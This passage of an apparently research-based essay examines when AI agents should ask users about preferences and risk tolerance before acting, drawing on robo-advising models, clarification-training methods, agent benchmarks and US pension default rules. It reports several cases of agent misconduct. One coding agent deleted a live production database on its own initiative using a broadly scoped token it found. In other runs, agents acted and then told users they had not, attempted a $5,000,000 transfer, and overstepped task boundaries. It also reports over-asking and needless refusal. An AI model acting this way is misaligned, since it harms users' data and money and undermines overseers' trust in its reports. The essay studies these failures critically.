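| Resident | Apartments, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | D, B, A, C |
| 3 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | B, D, A, C |

Apartment A is the right choice because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers A or C. A is the best choice either way, so the agent should choose it without asking. If the agent doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers A or B, it has to ask, because B would be the best choice if resident 1 ranked A last. The agent is missing one comparison by the same resident in both cases, but only the comparison between A and B could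 change its choice.

The residents might instead not say how to combine their preferences. Apartment D has the best average ranking and the most first places, so the agent can choose D without asking if those are the only two rules the residents might want. If they might also want the rule that avoids very bad results, which favours A, the agent should ask.

Sometimes no answer to a question can help, because no option meets all of the person's requirements. If residents want a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, and no apartment meets both limits, the agent should propose the smallest change to the limits that makes a choice possible. The same applies to a client who demands a high return and no possibility of loss.

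The shared-action rule resembles FINRA's view that a gap in a client's profile matters only if filling it could change the recommendation. If the same action is best under every possible preference, no answer can improve the decision, so neither the rule nor a value-of-information calculation supports asking. The two can differ when no single action is best for everyone. In the worked example, no action is best for both types, so the agent should ask under the shared-action rule, even if asking costs 15 and the answer is worth only 10.

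This is a serious problem for risk attitudes because they vary continuously. With the earlier assumptions about shares, a client with a γ of 3 should hold about 51% in shares and one with a γ of 3.5 about 44%. No single percentage is best for both, so an agent that accepted only the best one would have to ask. Yet if it chose 47.5%, either client would lose less than 10 a year on 100,000. A developer could avoid such questions by counting any action close enough to the best as acceptable. Someone would still have to decide how close an action must be and which risk attitudes to treat as possible.

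### Models that ask when they could act

Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 tasks involving apartments, meetings, the allocation of objects and the matching of two groups. The tasks came in pairs, with one task where the model could simply act and another where it had to ask or propose a change to the constraints. The table shows the three models for which they report both kinds of error.

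| Model | Correct decisions | Both tasks in a pair correct | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

The fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, made the correct decision in 83.5% of tasks. For the models in the table, most errors were unnecessary questions or proposals. In AM-Bench, by contrast, agents rarely asked about missing constraints. The prompt in the apartment tasks offered asking as an option and made the missing information easy to see. The results may differ because models overlook some gaps but ask too readily about the ones they notice.

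All four models did worse when the missing information was the rule for combining preferences than when it was someone's preference between two options. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, got both tasks right in 56% of the pairs with a missing rule and 81% of those with a missing preference. None of the tasks involved uncertain outcomes, but a risk attitude is more like a rule than a preference between two options, since it determines how to weigh good results against bad ones. Questions about risk may therefore be among the harder ones for models to judge.

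On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues specified exactly what an answer had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct pairs from 86% to 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84% to 94%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 74% to 89%. Specifying the answer's contents without asking for evidence helped less. Developers could easily adapt the evidence requirement to risk by having an agent write down what it would do for a cautious principal and for a bold one before it decides whether to ask.

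### Paying for the client's input

A robo-adviser, a program that manages a client's investments, repeatedly has to decide whether to consult the client. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which the program either invests by itself each month or asks the client to choose a portfolio. The client's risk aversion may differ between calm, intermediate and volatile markets. Clients also make mistakes, so the risk aversion implied by their choices varies around its true level.

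The program infers from each choice the risk aversion that would explain it, then averages these estimates. In each type of market, it asks a set number of times and then invests without asking. Unlike most methods that estimate risk tolerance from old records, this one lets the program decide when to collect new evidence and accounts for what that evidence costs the client.

Alsabah and colleagues estimated that asking a client to choose a portfolio costs the client 0.08% of their investment. They assumed the choice takes an hour, valued that hour at $29.51 using the median American household income, and divided it by an average investment of $37,500. Asking every month would cost the client about $350 a year. At the same hourly rate, a question that takes thirty seconds to answer costs about 25 cents, so an agent can justify asking simple questions much more often than asking someone to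 choose a portfolio.

The number of choices the program needs depends on how erratic the client is and how precise the estimate has to be. Suppose the possible levels of risk aversion are a distance ξ apart, the client's mistakes have a variance of σ², and the program may pick the wrong level with probability δ. Alsabah and colleagues prove that it never needs more than

$$1+\frac{4\sigma^2}{\delta\,\xi^2}$$

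choices in each type of market. If the client never makes mistakes, one choice is enough. If the levels are twice as close together, the limit is about four times as high.

On their scale, risk aversion runs from 2.2 to 8.3, and the client's mistakes can be as large as 3 in either direction. For a 90% chance of finding the right level, the formula requires 125 choices if the levels are 1 apart and about 12,400 if they are 0.1 apart. These numbers are much too pessimistic because the formula covers every possible pattern of mistakes. A standard approximation for averages gives about 34 and 3,400. Even 34 monthly choices would take nearly three years in one type of market. But the program can choose a good portfolio without knowing the exact level, and Alsabah and colleagues found that a finer scale added little to the client's results. This supports the short menus that Clatterbuck and colleagues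 recommend.

In simulations based on American market data, the robo-adviser did better for clients than they did by choosing a portfolio themselves every month, at a cost each time. It did better even when choosing was free, because averaging the clients' choices removed many of their mistakes. That result assumes that clients are right on average. If someone always chooses more caution than they would want on reflection, averaging their choices will only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong value.

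### Asking too often

Averaging also fails if the same mood affects several answers. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) studies clients who feel bolder after the market has done well and more timid after it has done badly. Their true risk aversion also changes as they age, gain or lose income, learn about investing, or live through a recession. The robo-adviser can observe the market and the economy, but it has to ask clients about their personal circumstances.

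If the program seldom asks, its information about the client becomes outdated. If it asks every month, each answer reflects whatever the market has just done. With longer gaps, good and bad months tend to cancel out, so recent returns distort the answers less. Capponi and colleagues prove that one frequency of contact minimises the difference between the client's actual risk aversion and the program's estimate. The program should ask less often if the client is easily swayed by the market, and more often if their personal circumstances change quickly.

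A simplified version of their model shows how the balance works. Let *T* be the number of months between questions, *d* the error that a month of personal change adds, and *b* the error from mood in an answer that reflects a single month's returns. The average error is roughly

$$\frac{b}{T}+\frac{dT}{2}$$

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*b*/*d*). If one month of market news distorts an answer as much as fifty months of personal change, the program should ask every ten months. If the distortion is twice as large, it should wait about fourteen.

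Wealthfront, a large American robo-adviser, allows clients one change of risk score a month and encourages those who attempt more than three in a year to find another investment manager, according to guidance quoted by Capponi and colleagues. This limit protects clients from passing moods, but it could also stop someone who has just lost a job and then received an inheritance from correcting their profile. An agent that asked why a client wanted a change could treat these cases differently.

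An AI agent that handles files or email could have the same problem. An owner who has just lost a document may demand approval for every deletion, then regret it a week later. Asking them three times that afternoon would not give the agent three independent answers. Neither robo-adviser model has been tested on real clients, and how quickly such moods fade outside finance is an open question.

### Training a model to ask

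Language models don't calculate the value of information by default, so researchers have tried to train them to ask better questions. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. The questions it learns to ask therefore depend on how the reward is calculated.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains small models with a method called CIGAsk. In one task, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model has to notice that it needs the year, ask for it and give the right figure. CIGAsk gives separate rewards for a correct final answer, for asking useful questions and for asking at the right time.

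The reward for usefulness measures how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer *y\**:

$$\log P(y^*\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without the reply})$$

Asking which year the user means earns a high reward because the answer identifies one figure. Vaguely asking for more context earns little if the user just repeats the original question. The reward for timing depends on whether annotators considered the user's request ambiguous.

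| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On 1,952 financial questions, the larger CIGAsk model asked a clarifying question on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. With only a prompt that let it choose when to ask, the same base model asked on about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. When trained without the timing reward, the model asked on about 17% of ambiguous requests. When trained without the usefulness reward, it still asked on about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Both rewards seem necessary, though the simulated user always cooperated and knew exactly what they wanted.

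In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for agents that carry out retail and airline requests. They trained a small separate model to watch the agent's tool calls and ask the user a question when needed. A question earns a reward if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Not asking earns zero, and an irrelevant question can earn a negative reward by distracting the model.

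Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with an average of 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged good. With one agent, success on airline tasks was then 8.0%, down from 14.3% without questions, so questions that look sensible can apparently do more harm than good. In a separate test, success peaked at a moderate limit on the number of questions, so asking too many can lower success as well as annoy the user.

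### Questions users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which information mattered in software tasks by removing details from bug descriptions. An agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Removing error messages seemed to lower it most, although the differences between types of information were uncertain. They then trained a model, CLARITI, with four rewards, which favour questions that the description doesn't already answer, that are specific to the problem, that a user could answer, and that concern the information most closely linked to success.

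| Questions from | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for questions that users could answer, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Whether users can answer a question matters for risk tolerance because few people know their γ, but most could say whether losing 20,000 would force them to change their plans. CLARITI comes closer to the value of information than methods that only reduce uncertainty, since it gives more weight to questions that affect the result. But it measures the result by whether the repaired program passes its tests, so a repair that merely fails counts the same as one that also destroys the user's data.

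Developers who can't train the model they use can change its prompt instead. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts an agent to rate, at each step, its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about what the user wants. If the uncertainty rating reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent must ask the user for clarification. The two ratings are separate because a single confidence score can make a hard but clear task look the same as an easy but vague one.

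Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked important details. The score combined the share of vague requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were necessary, with 1 being perfect. The average score was higher with two numbers than with one, at 0.68 versus 0.39 on household tasks and 0.46 versus 0.18 on shopping tasks. But the average success rate across all the benchmarks was slightly lower with two numbers (27.0%) than with one (28.6%). Matsnev suggests that the agents spent too much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear. Training may avoid this drawback, and Matsnev cites another method, SAGE-Agent, that raised a small model's accuracy in deciding when to clarify from 36.5% to 65.2%.

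### The size of a possible loss

None of the rewards in CIGAsk, CLARITI or Deng and colleagues' method depends on how much the user could lose. Deng and colleagues mention irreversible mistakes as a reason to ask, but their reward measures only how much the model learns about the user's goal. Settling the colour of a shirt can earn the same reward as settling whether to cancel an order, if the model is equally uncertain about both.

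The worked example shows that an agent can learn more about the principal without making a better decision. An answer that is right 65% of the time gives the agent some information, but it is worth nothing because the agent should play safe whichever answer it gets. If the value of every outcome were a thousand times larger, a perfect answer would give the agent exactly the same information but would be worth 10,000 instead of 10.

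CIGAsk's timing reward also sets a fixed threshold. If the model assigns a probability *q* to a request being ambiguous, asking earns an average of 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*), and not asking earns −0.3*q*. Taken alone, the reward therefore favours asking whenever *q* is above one third, whatever the consequences of a mistake. Matsnev's threshold of 0.5 doesn't depend on the stakes either.

Either threshold is far too high for an agent about to clear a database that would take 80 hours to rebuild. A thirty-second question that would reliably prevent that mistake is worth asking whenever the chance of the mistake is above 1 in 9,600. The same question is never worth asking about an edit the user can reverse in ten seconds. An agent with a fixed threshold will bother the user about trivial edits or take unacceptable risks with the database, and it will probably do both.

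These training methods also leave out the user's attitude to risk. Their simulated users have a definite goal or a correct answer in mind that a good question brings out. Someone who wants an agent to "invest this sensibly" may have no such answer ready. A developer could give simulated users different levels of γ, score the agent's final choice by its certainty equivalent for that user, and subtract a penalty for each question. The agent would then score higher for asking when the stakes were high and the user's attitude could change the decision. The basic idea dates back at least to the early 2000s, when researchers cited by Li and colleagues chose questions about people's preferences by their effect on the decision.

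The simulated users in such training would also need to give unreliable answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CIGAsk's training assumed a cooperative user who could answer accurately, and the clients in Bakshi and colleagues' scripted clarification test gave equally clear answers. A model trained only with such users gets no training in discounting hesitant replies, and may take a large risk based on an answer the user would change next month.

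## Whether agents ask before risky actions

An agent that properly weighed the value of asking a question would ask more readily as the possible loss grew. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, without asking anyone. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

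The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Tom's Hardware quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the agent ran into an obstacle and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume hosted by a company called Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent found an access token for the whole account on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command, which took effect immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay to the route the agent had used.

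The instruction didn't specify what the agent could touch outside the staging environment or how sure it had to be before deleting anything. But the agent hardly needed to know Crane's risk tolerance, because almost no owner would risk a live database for a minor repair. The agent seems to have misjudged how much was at stake. One incident can't show how common such mistakes are, so researchers have tested agents on many vague instructions.

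### When a mistake could do more damage

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, the most direct test of whether agents become more careful as the stakes rise. The benchmark has 69 families of software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, reversing a release or silencing an alert. Each family has one correct action and 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and how far the damage from a mistake could spread (two levels). An instruction with a vague target might refer to "the old one" when several items fit. At the higher damage level, the same operation takes place on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and could not be reversed.

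The agents could run any command without approval. A program compared the system before and after each run, and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to.

Agents violated at least one of these boundaries in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 55.8–67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted, and agents often stopped without changing anything.

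| Model and harness | Acted | Violations, all runs | Violations, runs that acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

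Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was higher (64.0% of runs) as when it was lower (65.5%). Three of the five combinations acted 3 to 5 points less often at the higher level, and the other two barely changed or acted slightly more. A careful agent's rate should have fallen much further. Such an agent would still act on a clear instruction regardless of the possible damage, but in 15 of the 16 combinations of intent and target, at least one was not fully clear.

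The test may somewhat understate how careful agents are, because only the wording of the instruction changed. An agent that inspected the machine's files and services would have found no further sign of danger. Two of the three models are also small, and all three are now old.

A vague target did far more harm. When the agent acted, the share of correct actions with no violation fell from 67.9% with the most precise target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Agents did ask more often as the target became less certain. The paper's explanation is that an agent can easily ask which of three branches the user means, whereas a warning about damage doesn't point to a missing fact. An unstated risk tolerance is hard to ask about for the same reason. The agent would have to turn the danger into a question, such as whether the user would rather keep all three branches than risk deleting the wrong one.

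### Knowing when to hold back

An agent that refused every request would never damage anything, so a fair test must also penalise needless refusals. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other, because of a single change such as a missing detail or a failed tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that decides at random whether to act gets at most 25% right.

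Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right, at 59.5%. On average, the models correctly acted on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have. One of the eight categories covers high-stakes actions, and the last column below shows how often each model held back on the high-stakes task when it had handled the matching task correctly.

| Model | Both tasks right, all categories | Both tasks right, high stakes | Held back when stakes were high |
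|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 48.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 26.1% | 35.0% |

The models were also no more careful when a task would change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only asked for information. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. A change isn't always high-stakes, so this is weaker evidence about stakes than UnderSpecBench provides, but it supports the same conclusion.

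Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back, agents acted and then told the user they hadn't. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

More capable models were not reliably better at refusing or asking when they should. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved by 13 and 22 points on tasks that called for this, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it while getting better at completing tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that improving one skill doesn't improve the other, so developers have to work on each separately.

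### Models that ask too much or too little

Counting refusals and questions together doesn't show how well an agent asks. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks to make 285 vague versions, then let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks covering online tool use, office work in a simulated company, and programming. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

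| Model | Online tools | Office work | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. With the online tools, GPT-5.2 solved 42% of tasks at least once in three attempts when it couldn't ask questions and 74% when it could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points with fewer than half as many questions. In programming, however, asking more often helped. GPT-5.2's success rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%.

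Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when the prompt described the user as busy. Across 300 runs with the online tools, it asked 266 questions when the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described the user as a busy executive. Its gain from asking also fell from 25.6 points to 16.7 on a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks. The prompt told it to interrupt the executive only to avoid a factual failure, so it may simply have been following instructions. That would still be useful, since a developer could write a similar instruction about irreversible actions. LHAW can't show whether this would work, because the worst result of a wrong guess in its tasks is a failed task.

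Agents that write research reports ask even less. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers logged their questions to such an agent. In 176 cases, the final question contained details missing from the first attempt, mostly limits on scope, precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to use. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and recorded whether agents asked about the missing details, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks, with all three kinds of detail removed.

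| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the user's preferences were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 2.1% of runs and the other two agents never asked. Of the three kinds of missing information, preferences are the closest to risk attitude. Not asking was often reasonable, because answers were usually only slightly worse without the preferences. But in many runs the agents didn't notice that the preferences were missing, so that can't have been their reason for not asking in those runs.

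In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that ignored the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that this may be because agents notice mainly the worst gaps, which are the hardest to fill by guessing. Stating an assumption still lets the user correct it, but this is much less useful before an irreversible action than in a report. A user who sees a wrong assumption at the top of a report can run the search again, whereas a note that the agent assumed a folder was unwanted doesn't help once the folder has been deleted.

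### What agents see before an irreversible act

The most recent evidence, from November 2026, is more encouraging about the newest models. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models then available: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents received requests for irreversible actions, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when there might be two reservations in that name. The researchers varied how much the search tool revealed about the second reservation. The table shows how often the agents went ahead.

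| What exists and what the search shows | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two, but only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two, only the first shown, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% |

Earlier agents often cancelled the reservation they could see even though the search results indicated that there was another. The newest models always opened the second reservation when the search results included it in their count, and then never cancelled either one. When the results gave no sign of a second reservation, these models cancelled about as often as when there was only one. No agent could be expected to do better without a reason to suspect a second one.

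The user's claims also gave agents something to check. In another set of tasks, the user asked agents to delete something still in use, such as a folder with a file in it. The earlier agents that reliably acted on valid requests went ahead in 67% of these runs when the user said nothing about the contents, and in 28% when the user wrongly said the folder was empty. A false statement about other records had the opposite effect. When the user claimed there was only one reservation but the search found two, the share of runs in which agents went ahead rose from 65% to 78%.

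One variation did change how serious a mistake would be, by telling 13 earlier agents that they could undo the action. Agents that had previously held back became more willing to act, so they do seem to pay some attention to whether a mistake is permanent. But of the 12 that acted after the search counted a second record, 11 mentioned that record to the user in no more than half of those runs, so users often wouldn't have known there might be a mistake to undo.

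Given their results, the newest models might do better on UnderSpecBench than older ones did. These models check the facts when a tool's output suggests a problem. But the tasks only required the agent to find out which reservation the user meant, so the results don't show whether the models would ask how much risk the user accepts.

### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Benchmarks use invented tasks, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), and experienced users in about 9%.

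Those questions were mostly about how to do the work. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

Agents that ask more often on complex tasks don't necessarily ask more often on risky ones. Rewriting a large program can be complex but easy to reverse, while a one-line command can delete a database. Anthropic estimated risk in a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. The published figures don't show how often the agents asked before taking those actions.

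Claude Code's interruptions in real use are not directly comparable with the 44.5% of UnderSpecBench runs in which it asked a question. Nearly every instruction in UnderSpecBench has something missing, whereas most real requests are probably clear enough. Suppose 2% of real turns need a question. An agent that asks in 40% of those turns and 1% of the rest will ask in about 1.8% of all turns. So will an agent that asks in only 5% of the turns that need a question and 1.7% of the rest. Usage data would show about the same rate for both agents, but on a benchmark of vague requests the first would ask eight times as often as the second.

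UnderSpecBench also has a correct action for every task, while Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude classified the conversations because Anthropic's privacy rules kept staff from reading them. No one was watching in UnderSpecBench, whereas Claude Code's users could interrupt, and its default settings required them to approve each action. A model that takes risks in a benchmark might therefore do little damage in normal use. The benchmark figures are better evidence of what happens when a user turns approvals off and stops watching.

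### The model and the software around it

How often an agent asks depends partly on the model. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in two harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in OpenCode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests that Codex makes asking an obvious option, but does not test this.

The extra questions did not make Codex-5.1-mini safer. It violated a boundary in 32.6% of all runs in the Codex harness and 32.2% in OpenCode. In Codex it less often gave a report or plan instead of acting, but it also completed fewer tasks safely (15.5%, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode). So it seems to have asked more when it would have done no harm. A developer who measured only the asking rate would wrongly conclude that the change of harness had made the model safer.

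Some failures depend mostly on the tools. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop whose search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models still did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the tool to return an account only after the user had given the right street address. Agents could no longer reach the wrong account, and they completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer. In the PocketOS case, a narrower access token or a 48-hour delay would have limited the harm whatever the model did.

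Anthropic has since moved part of the decision about when to ask out of the main model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August, a separate automatic check would replace most approval requests for many users. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and Claude then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Within Anthropic, it stopped Claude from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Cursor reports that in its similar mode, only about 7% of chats interrupt the user even once. The February figures therefore describe a product that has since changed, and a low rate of interruptions is now weak evidence of how cautious the model itself is.

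These checks respond to possible damage, which the models in UnderSpecBench mostly failed to do. The developer again decides how dangerous an action must look before the software blocks it, although users can switch the checks off or add their own rules.

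## What caution costs

An agent that plays safe can do harm even when nobody can point to a loss afterwards, as when an automatic check blocks a harmless command or an agent leaves someone's savings in cash. The best evidence comes from American workplace pensions, where employers have had to choose investments for millions of people who never said how much risk they wanted.

### Savers who never chose

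In a 401(k) plan, employees put part of their pay into a retirement account and decide how to invest it. By the late 1990s some companies were enrolling new employees automatically, so they needed an investment for people who didn't pick one. They often chose a money-market fund, which holds very short-term debt and rarely falls in value, or a stable-value fund, which pays interest like a bond fund while protecting the money invested.

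Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan in April 1998. Unless they objected, the company put 3% of their pay into a money-market fund. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, 86% of those hired after the change were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it.

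Of the new participants, 71% still had the company's default settings, saving exactly 3% in the money-market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen. After 15 months, 57% still had those settings. Stock funds received 16% of the new participants' contributions, compared with roughly 70% of earlier participants'. Low earners were the least likely to move away from the default.

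Greater caution can't fully explain why these savers differed from people who had joined by choice. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees were saving 3% but would otherwise have joined at a different rate. Some people also seem to have taken the default as advice. Among longer-serving employees, who still had to choose their own investments, those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to pick the money-market fund than those who had joined before it. A user might similarly take an AI agent's cautious choice as a recommendation.

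The older default, not joining, cost employees even more. Once an employee had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar they saved, up to 6% of pay. Someone on $40,000 who saved nothing gave up up to $1,200 a year, and someone who stayed at 3% gave up $600. Automatic enrolment helped the first person but could hurt someone who would have saved more without it. In Madrian and Shea's simulations, as quoted by Econlib, automatic enrolment could even lower total savings in the plan within a few years.

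### Why the regulator chose more risk

The US government responded with the Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007). The rule protects employers from liability for investment losses when they put the money of savers who give no instructions into an approved type of default and meet certain conditions, such as giving notice. The main approved types are funds that become more conservative as the saver ages, balanced funds that suit a plan's members as a whole, and accounts that a professional manages according to the saver's age. All must mix shares with bonds or similar assets, and none has to take account of the individual's risk tolerance.

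The rule protects an employer's use of a money-market or similar fund for only 120 days after a person's first contribution. New employees are most likely to leave the plan in that period, and the employer can then return their money without a loss. Employers may use such a fund for longer, but without that protection. The rule also covers stable-value investments made before it took effect, because moving that money could trigger charges.

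The Department's main reason was that cash-like funds would probably earn too little over a working life to pay for retirement. It also worried that savers would see the funds' inclusion as an official endorsement, and that employers might prefer them because an account that never shows a loss seems less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Developers of AI agents have a similar incentive to favor caution, because users will complain about losing money or a folder but may never notice that they missed thirty years of growth.

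The Department assumed average annual returns, after inflation and fees, of about 0.9% on money-market funds, 2.5% on government bonds and 4.2% on shares. At those rates, 100,000 left untouched from age 35 to 65 grows to about 129,000 in a money-market fund. It grows to about 265,000 in the Department's model of an age-based fund, which holds 65% in shares at age 35 and 35% at age 65.

The national forecast was less dramatic. By 2034, the Department expected the rule and related legislation to add between $70 billion and $134 billion to retirement accounts, but only $5 billion to $7 billion would come from better investment returns, and most of the rest from wider automatic enrolment. The gain from returns was small partly because the Department assumed that half of automatically enrolled savers would have had a diversified default anyway. It also expected some people to lose money. In its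 lower estimate, 0.6 million people over 65 would lose a total of $0.3 billion a year in pension income, while 1.6 million would gain $1.3 billion.

Critics objected that the new defaults would expose cautious people to too much risk. The Department replied that its primary aim was to increase retirement savings, not to match each person's risk tolerance. It added that anyone who disliked the default could change it, but the problem arose because people seldom do. Reviewers raised the same concern about low-paid workers, and the Department answered partly by pointing to their larger pensions. However, a larger average pension may not compensate someone who hates risk.

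The Department also replied that a mixed fund would suit most people's attitudes anyway, and the earlier portfolio formula supports this. Under the earlier assumptions about shares, a fund with 60% in shares and 40% in cash beats pure cash for anyone with a γ below about 5.1. If shares earn only 3.3% a year more than cash instead of 5%, as the Department's figures imply, the threshold falls to about 3.4. By Dohmen and colleagues' rough conversion, even people who rate their willingness to take risks at 0 out of 10 have a γ of about 2.9. So the all-cash default was probably too cautious even for most cautious savers.

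Even Buchak's cautious default need not lead to cash if the agent considers the whole period. Under the 5% assumption, shares are worth about 9% less than cash over one year but about 75% more over thirty. These figures assume that years are independent, that every pound counts equally, and that the agent's attitude to risk follows a power curve passing through her suggested limit. An agent that applied the same attitude separately each year would keep the money in cash for all thirty years.

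This doesn't show that an agent should buy shares with 100,000 it finds in a current account. Employers knew that the money was for retirement and roughly when each person would retire, but the agent may be looking at money for a house deposit due next month. The 120-day exception is a better model for that case. The agent could hold the money safely while it waits for an answer, as long as it keeps asking what the money is for. At 5% a year, keeping 100,000 out of the market for 120 days costs about 1,600 on average, which is a reasonable price for the answer.

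### The price of milder caution

An agent can also be cautious without staying in cash. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce Schwab portfolios with their hypothetical past returns. The table shows what $10,000 would become in thirty years at those returns.

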